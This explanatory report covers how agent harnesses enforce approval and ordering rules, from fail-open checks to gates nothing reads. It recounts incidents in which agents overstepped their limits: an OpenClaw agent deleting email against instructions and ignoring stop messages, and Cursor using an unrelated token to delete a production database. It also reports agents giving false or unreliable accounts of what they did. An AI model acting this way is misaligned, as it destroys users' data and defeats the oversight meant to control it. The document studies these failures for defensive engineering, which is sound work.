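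Agent frameworks can also let one action run while a person is deciding whether to approve another. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks, five of which can ask for approval before an action: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's agent kit. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch of the run, and another action in the same step went ahead.

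If the shop runs the approval request and `issue_refund` in parallel, the refund goes out before the employee has answered. Even if `issue_refund` waits, a `close_return` call from the same reply may run and mark the order as refunded. If the employee then says no, the record is wrong.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 363 actions that came after it on the same path did. A developer can avoid the fault by making the payment depend on the approval in the workflow. Every other action with lasting effects needs its own dependency or check. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models Khan tested made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. A shop might not notice it until a model requested two changes together.

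When developers write a workflow as a graph, a program can search it for routes that no check covers before anyone runs it. *Agentproof* (2026) describes such a tool. Among 18 selected workflows, it found 5 with structural defects such as dead ends, and 10 that lacked a human approval step that the policy required. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how common these faults are. The search also needs a graph that restricts the order of steps, which an ordinary tool loop does not have.

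### A check that allows the action when it fails

*Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as falling back to a less secure state than necessary after an error. The problem is not specific to agents. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* describes the mishandling of exceptional conditions as a category in OWASP's widely used list of web security risks.

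Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps of this kind in 30 systems. Gemini CLI has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. In the version they studied, five of the check's six possible outcomes allowed the call, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later guards would have blocked the call if the check had reported an error, but it returned an ordinary approval after each failure.

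A refund shop could introduce the same fault if, to keep customers from waiting, its code around `check_refund` returned "approved" whenever the checking service timed out. The harness would record that approval in the trace, and a correctly written gate in front of `issue_refund` would allow the refund based on that record.

Often the fault is only a matter of which answer the program tests for:

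```
Fails open:                       Fails closed:
if verdict = "not eligible":      if verdict = "approved":
    refuse                            run issue_refund
else:                             else:
    run issue_refund                  refuse
```

The two versions behave identically when the verdict is one of the two expected words. If the verdict is empty or misspelled, the left version issues the refund and the right one denies it. The code around `check_refund` should also return a separate result, such as "no verdict", when the service fails, so the harness can retry the check or call in an employee.

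### An action the harness never offered

In 138 gaps across 28 systems, the program doesn't check that the model's chosen action is one it was offered. One of these gaps, in Goose, lets a model call a tool missing from its list. Such gaps can cause harm even without an attacker. In JARVIS, an agent that chooses among other AI models, Weng and colleagues saw the model pick an identifier that was in the full catalogue but not among the candidates it had received.

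The harness therefore has to compare the name of the called tool with the list it sent the model for that turn. Suppose the shop's harness also contains `adjust_balance`, which only employees should use. If the harness checked only that a tool was registered, it would accept a call to `adjust_balance` from the refund agent.

### A verdict that does not control the action

A gate can make the correct decision and still have no effect. In Skyvern, a browser agent, a policy component determines that an action should be denied, but the code that carries out actions never reads the decision. A shop could create the same fault by running a new gate in logging mode for a week and then forgetting to connect it. The log would show "denied" next to refunds that went out anyway. The fix is to have the gate make the payment call, so that no other code can reach the payment function.

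An approval can also cover less than the action that follows it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories in which a product's lasting effects exceeded what someone had approved. In 12 of them, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other 5, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on, such as a script or a configuration entry, had changed. The paper selected advisories with this fault, so they show what forms it takes but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

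In the shop, an employee might approve "refund for order A17" on a screen that does not show the amount, and the agent could then pay too much. To prevent this, the approval has to include the exact arguments of the call. OpenAI's agent kit does something similar by tying a decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. The employee might also approve $50, after which a colleague refunds $30 of it by hand before the agent pays the full sum. To prevent this, the payment function has to recheck the order and pay in a single step that no other change can interrupt.

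### Which gaps could do harm

Weng and colleagues found 1,697 gaps and excluded 83% of them as having no security consequences, for example because another check stops the bad value or because the only effect is a failed run. For each of the remaining 290, they traced a complete path from a bad reply to a harmful effect. They found that enforcing the missing constraint would break or narrow that path for 114 of these gaps.

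| Type of gap | All gaps | On an output that could do harm | Enforcing the constraint would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not compared with those on offer | 138 | 26 | 23 |
| Check on the main path only | 101 | 30 | 23 |
| More tools or powers than the task needs | 90 | 15 | 10 |
| Failure treated as approval or as a normal result | 146 | 23 | 1 |

Comparing the proposed action with the available actions is the most promising repair, because it would completely break the harmful path in 19 of the 26 cases. Failing open is the most common fault in the table, but it almost never contributed to a harmful path. This is partly because the exclusions removed faults that need a non-default setting, and Gemini CLI's policy check is off by default. A shop that relies on a single gate for its payments should still treat failing open as serious, because an outage would turn the gate off for every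 customer.

The 114 gaps come from 60 faults, and Weng and colleagues confirmed 38 of these in running software. For 15 of the 22 they could not confirm, the model or its hosting service blocked generation of the harmful value. Those agents may become vulnerable if their developers switch models.

### What small fixes can and cannot close

Weng and colleagues wrote a patch for each of the 38 confirmed faults. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. They stopped the original problem in all 38 cases and a variation of it in 35, and they closed 23 of the faults completely. Existing tests ran for 19 of the patched faults and all passed, which is some evidence that the patches did not break normal behaviour.

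Patches did not resolve the other 15. Some required a judgement about meaning, which a fixed pattern cannot provide. Some agents ran generated code inside their own process, where a patch could not create a firm boundary, and others needed infrastructure that a patch cannot add. In three cases, the remaining problem lay outside the constraint or was a risk the developers had accepted.

Code can fully enforce the shop's main rule because checking it takes only a lookup. A rule like "refund only damaged items" calls for judgement, so code can at most require evidence before the payment, such as a photograph and an inspection result.

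*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) divides rules in the same way. It turns a project's written instructions for coding agents into executable checks. Where a rule needs judgement, a language model reviews the change but can only warn, to avoid blocking acceptable work. On 300 programming tasks, agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints when they received feedback from the checks and 67.0% when they had only the prompt. The constraints covered code style and project structure as well as forbidden commands, so the difference doesn't measure how well checks enforce order.

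Developers don't always attribute such faults to the harness. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bug reports from Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI in which a failure depended on both the model's reply and how the program handled it. In 67 reports, the model had ignored an instruction. Developers merged a change to the harness in 11 of these cases and attributed the problem to the model in 22.

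A user asked for a check that would keep Codex from overwriting the user's own edits. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." A check in code can fail or get in the way, but waiting for a better model leaves users to find silent failures themselves. Of the 67 failures, 54 produced no error or warning, so users had to discover them by inspecting the agent's work.

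### Keeping the checks working

Tests of agents' defences are much rarer than the defences themselves. Of the 157 projects that Dai and colleagues examined, 137 had conventional software tests, but only 8 had tests that try to mislead the agent with hostile text or prompts. For each route to a powerful action, they recommend a test that fails if someone removes the required check. The refund shop could cover the faults described above with five tests, run on a copy of the system that cannot move real money.

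| Test | Correct result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Request an unapproved payment by every route | Every route refuses | A route without the check |
| Make `check_refund` time out | No payment | Failing open |
| Request an existing tool that is not on the current list | The harness rejects it | No comparison with the offered tools |
| Set the gate to deny everything | No payment | A verdict that nothing reads |
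| Change the amount after approval | No payment | An approval not tied to the call |

New faults will still appear after checks are added. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) covers 118 agent failures recorded over about six weeks in a personal repository of documents and scripts. The most common failure was outdated documentation. Each new automatic check stopped one form of it, but another appeared within one to nine days.

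Some checks may become unnecessary as models change. Aliabadi replayed five old failures on a newer model, with and without their fixes. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not return even without the fix. With only three runs per condition, this is weak evidence that a fix is obsolete, and none of the tasks involved a customer trying to get around a rule. The results are still a reason to retest old prompt instructions and slow or error-prone checks after a change of model. A lookup before each payment adds very little overhead, so the shop should keep it even if the current model never triggers a refusal.

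## Reports of agents acting before a required step

The ordering rule that users write most often is probably "ask before you act", a precedence rule that requires the user's approval first. Most users write it as a sentence in a prompt, and in 2026 millions of people read about two losses involving such sentences. In the first, the agent clearly acted too early. The second mainly concerns what the agent had the power to do, although it is usually described as another case of acting too early.

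### Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted that an agent had deleted email from her inbox against her instructions (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model run commands on the user's computer. Yue had told the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of messages.

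The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. When a conversation approaches the limit on how much text the model can read at once, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. According to VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of the program's maintainers, roughly the last 20,000 tokens stay intact. Yue gave her instruction before the agent loaded the email, so the instruction was probably in the summarized part. If the summary kept the clean-up task but dropped her condition, the model would have had no instruction to wait.

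That account is plausible, and the maintainer accepts it, but Yue left the question open. When another user suggested that a standing instruction to be proactive was the cause, she replied that she had already deleted every such line she could find, might have missed one, and had not figured that part out. Her screenshot shows the agent's commands and her own messages, but not the full text in the model's context.

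The screenshot shows that her attempts to stop the agent worked no better than the original rule. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She ended the run by killing the processes on the computer itself.

OpenClaw already had a gate that could have enforced her rule. A copy of OpenClaw's *Exec Approvals* saved in March describes a setting that holds every command until the user approves it, which the user can do from a chat app. The screenshot shows no approval request, so the gate was apparently off or set to allow these commands. By May, OpenClaw said that commands ran without approval prompts by default. It is unclear whether that was also the default in February.

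Even with the gate on, the agent might have been able to delete mail without approval. The March version also let users list programs that could run without approval, whatever the agent used them for. The agent searched Yue's mail with a command-line mail program and presumably used the same one to delete. If Yue had listed that program to avoid approving every search, the deletions would not have needed approval either. By July, OpenClaw let users restrict a listed program to particular arguments, so that searches can run without approval while deletions still require it.

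Right after the incident, the agent apologized and wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. OpenClaw reloads that file from disk, so the rule survives compaction, but no program checks that the agent follows it. The maintainer recommends putting lasting rules in files, but warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and that real safety needs permission gates.

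The other change was a code release by OpenClaw (2026), with the following day's date as its version number. It made the program treat more phrases as stop commands, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The release notes do not mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might still reach the model as ordinary text. Stopping faster limits the damage but does not prevent the first deletion, which happens before anyone types the phrase.

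### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, using the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when a credential did not match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains, and it used the token to send Railway one deletion request. The volume held the live database, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it.

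In a message it wrote afterwards, the agent quoted two of its instructions. One was never to guess. The other forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of source code, "unless the user explicitly requests them." Notebookcheck reported that the agent admitted to breaking every safety rule it had, but the git rule was the only quoted one that required approval, and it did not cover the agent's deletion of a database volume. Crane does not say that he had told the agent to ask before deleting data.

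The case is therefore a poor example of an ordering failure. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the agent did not take an approved action too soon. It went beyond its task with a credential it had no reason to use. A general "ask first" rule would have applied, and a gate enforcing one might have helped, but the larger fault is that a token kept for domain settings could delete a database.

Railway did not stop or delay the request. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. This difference could also cause harm without an agent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a user reports deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and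 permanent.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says that the token in this incident had the broadest access because the setup page did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since the narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach, while Crane wanted one that could only change domains.

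Railway recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said this took about 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway then added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to make token permissions clearer. When Tom's Hardware published its follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss.

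Unlike an approval gate, the delay lets an agent request a deletion at any time, but Railway waits 48 hours and erases the data only if nobody has objected. This protects against deletions by any route through Railway's interface and requires no extra clicks from users, but somebody has to notice in time. Crane asked for a stronger check, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name. But an agent that can look up the name can also type it. A confirmation sent by text to the owner's phone is safer, and one sent by email is safe only if the agent cannot read the owner's mail.

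### Would a confirmation gate have stopped both?

Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes a personal assistant whose harness holds every call that could change data until the user presses a button. The harness treats a tool as able to change data unless it is labelled read-only, so a forgotten label leads to an unnecessary approval request instead of an unapproved change. Each approval covers only the exact call the user saw and expires after ten minutes.

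This design would enforce "ask before you act" for Lambert's own assistant, which has separate tools for reading and writing. The two agents in the news ran shell commands, and a single shell tool can search mail, delete it or contact a hosting provider. A gate that treats the shell as a writing tool would have held both deletions for confirmation, but it would also have held every search. Lambert groups up to six identical calls into one request to avoid sending too many confirmations, which people tend to stop reading.

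Crane would then have had to judge a line of code that included a volume's ID but did not show that the volume held live customer data. The gate would have guaranteed that somebody approved the command before it ran, but not that they understood it.

Approval also loses its value if the agent gives it. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* recounts an earlier loss at the education site DataTalks.Club, where a developer named Grigorev had an agent run Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers. Terraform can list its planned changes before it makes them, so a person can object. Grigorev had delegated the plan, the changes and the deletion to the agent, so no person reviewed the plan. His remedies were extra backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, which do not change how the agent behaves.

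### Disorder without a disaster

*Make it possible to restrict the order of tools during agent executions* is a request filed with the makers of an agent module for Drupal, a system for running websites. In it, the developer shashikanth171 writes that agents sometimes run tools in an order that makes no sense. For example, an agent may try to save content before it has looked up which types of content the site has, or call a destructive tool several times. The only remedy shashikanth171 mentions is making the prompt longer by trial and error.

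The developer asks for a setting on each tool that names its prerequisite, as Katta's library provides, and for options to make a tool run only once, first or last. A gate can handle most of these requests. "Only once" needs a record of whether the tool has already succeeded, and "first" makes the tool a prerequisite for every other tool. "Last" is partly a completion duty, so it also needs a final-answer gate.

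The request contains no failure count, mentions no harm, and leaves the section for a proposed solution empty. It is useful as evidence because someone with no loss to publicize ran into the problem in ordinary work and concluded that rewording the prompt was not a good enough solution.

*AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, published by DZone in October 2026, describes a check that software developer Markus Eisele wrote in code. He wanted a coding agent to change some source files and leave the application's configuration alone, so he put the check in front of a file-editing tool. The agent made the right changes and the test passed. Eisele learned only from the list of tool calls that the agent had made both edits with a different editing tool, so his check had never run.

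The rule here restricted which files the agent could touch, not the order of its steps, and the agent didn't break it. But a gate that requires approval before an edit would have missed the same two edits. The report is useful because the result looked exactly like success. When an agent behaves well, the files end up the same whether a check approves everything or never runs.

Eisele's second attempt blocked a permitted edit. The check now covered the tool, but the data it received did not have the documented format, so it could not find the file's location. This mistake was much easier to notice than the first. He then tested whether the check covered each editing tool, whether it could read its input, and which files had changed on disk. He still left shell commands outside the check for his experiment.

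A refund shop can run a similar test every day by comparing the payment provider's record of all refunds with the gate's log of all verdicts. A refund with no matching verdict took a route that the gate does not cover, whether or not the customer was entitled to the money. This comparison catches routes that nobody thought to test, but only after the refund has been paid.

### How much weight a case report can bear

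The sequence of events in the PocketOS case is unusually well supported because two sides with opposing interests agree on it. Crane blamed Railway and consulted lawyers, and Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", but both describe the same request, sent with the same token, to an interface that deleted immediately. Details that only one side supplies are less reliable. Crane's article quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive but later complains that he has not responded publicly. Crane also published it before the recovery, so it describes the loss of three months of reservations that the company soon got back.

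Early versions of these reports continue to circulate after they have been corrected. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". Reports also become exaggerated as people repeat them. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes a speaker at a Barcelona conference who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox.

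Users can also report a deletion that didn't happen. In May 2026, danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had erased a database. Railway's support bot replied that, according to the user's screenshots, the agent had only proposed the deletion and the changes had been discarded.

The agent's own explanation is not evidence of the cause. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." Yue's question itself contained the rule, so the model could have given this answer even if, as one theory holds, compaction had erased the rule. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point about the PocketOS "confession", which the model generated in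 reply to an accusation.

These apologies share similar wording. Yue's agent told her "you're right to be upset". In November, after Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes while renumbering pages, it wrote "You're right to be angry", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. An agent's statements can also be false. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, although Fortune (2025) reported that it had been instructed not to proceed without human approval. The agent then said the data was gone for good, but Vanlightly notes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The harness's trace, its settings and the text sent to the model would be far better evidence of the cause than the agent's own account, but victims rarely publish all three.

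Case reports cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the runs that went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. The rate would be about 1.9% if those cases came from 10,000 runs, but about one in 530,000 if they came from 100 million. Cyera also sells security products, so it has a reason to look for such cases. Measuring a failure rate requires controlled tests like those of Kamath and colleagues.

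The cases that reach the public also tend to be dramatic. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days and Yue's had close to 10 million, while the page with Eisele's article, which is more useful to someone building a gate, showed 309. People rarely post about an agent that waited for approval or a gate that blocked a deletion.

A user's own record of success can mislead for the same reason. Suppose Yue had run her workflow once a day for three weeks without a failure. Even if the runs were independent and the real inbox were like the test one, 21 clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13%, at the 95% confidence level. But the real inbox was different. If Yue's explanation is right, runs on the small test inbox would not have revealed the problem, however many she did, because none would have been long enough to trigger compaction.
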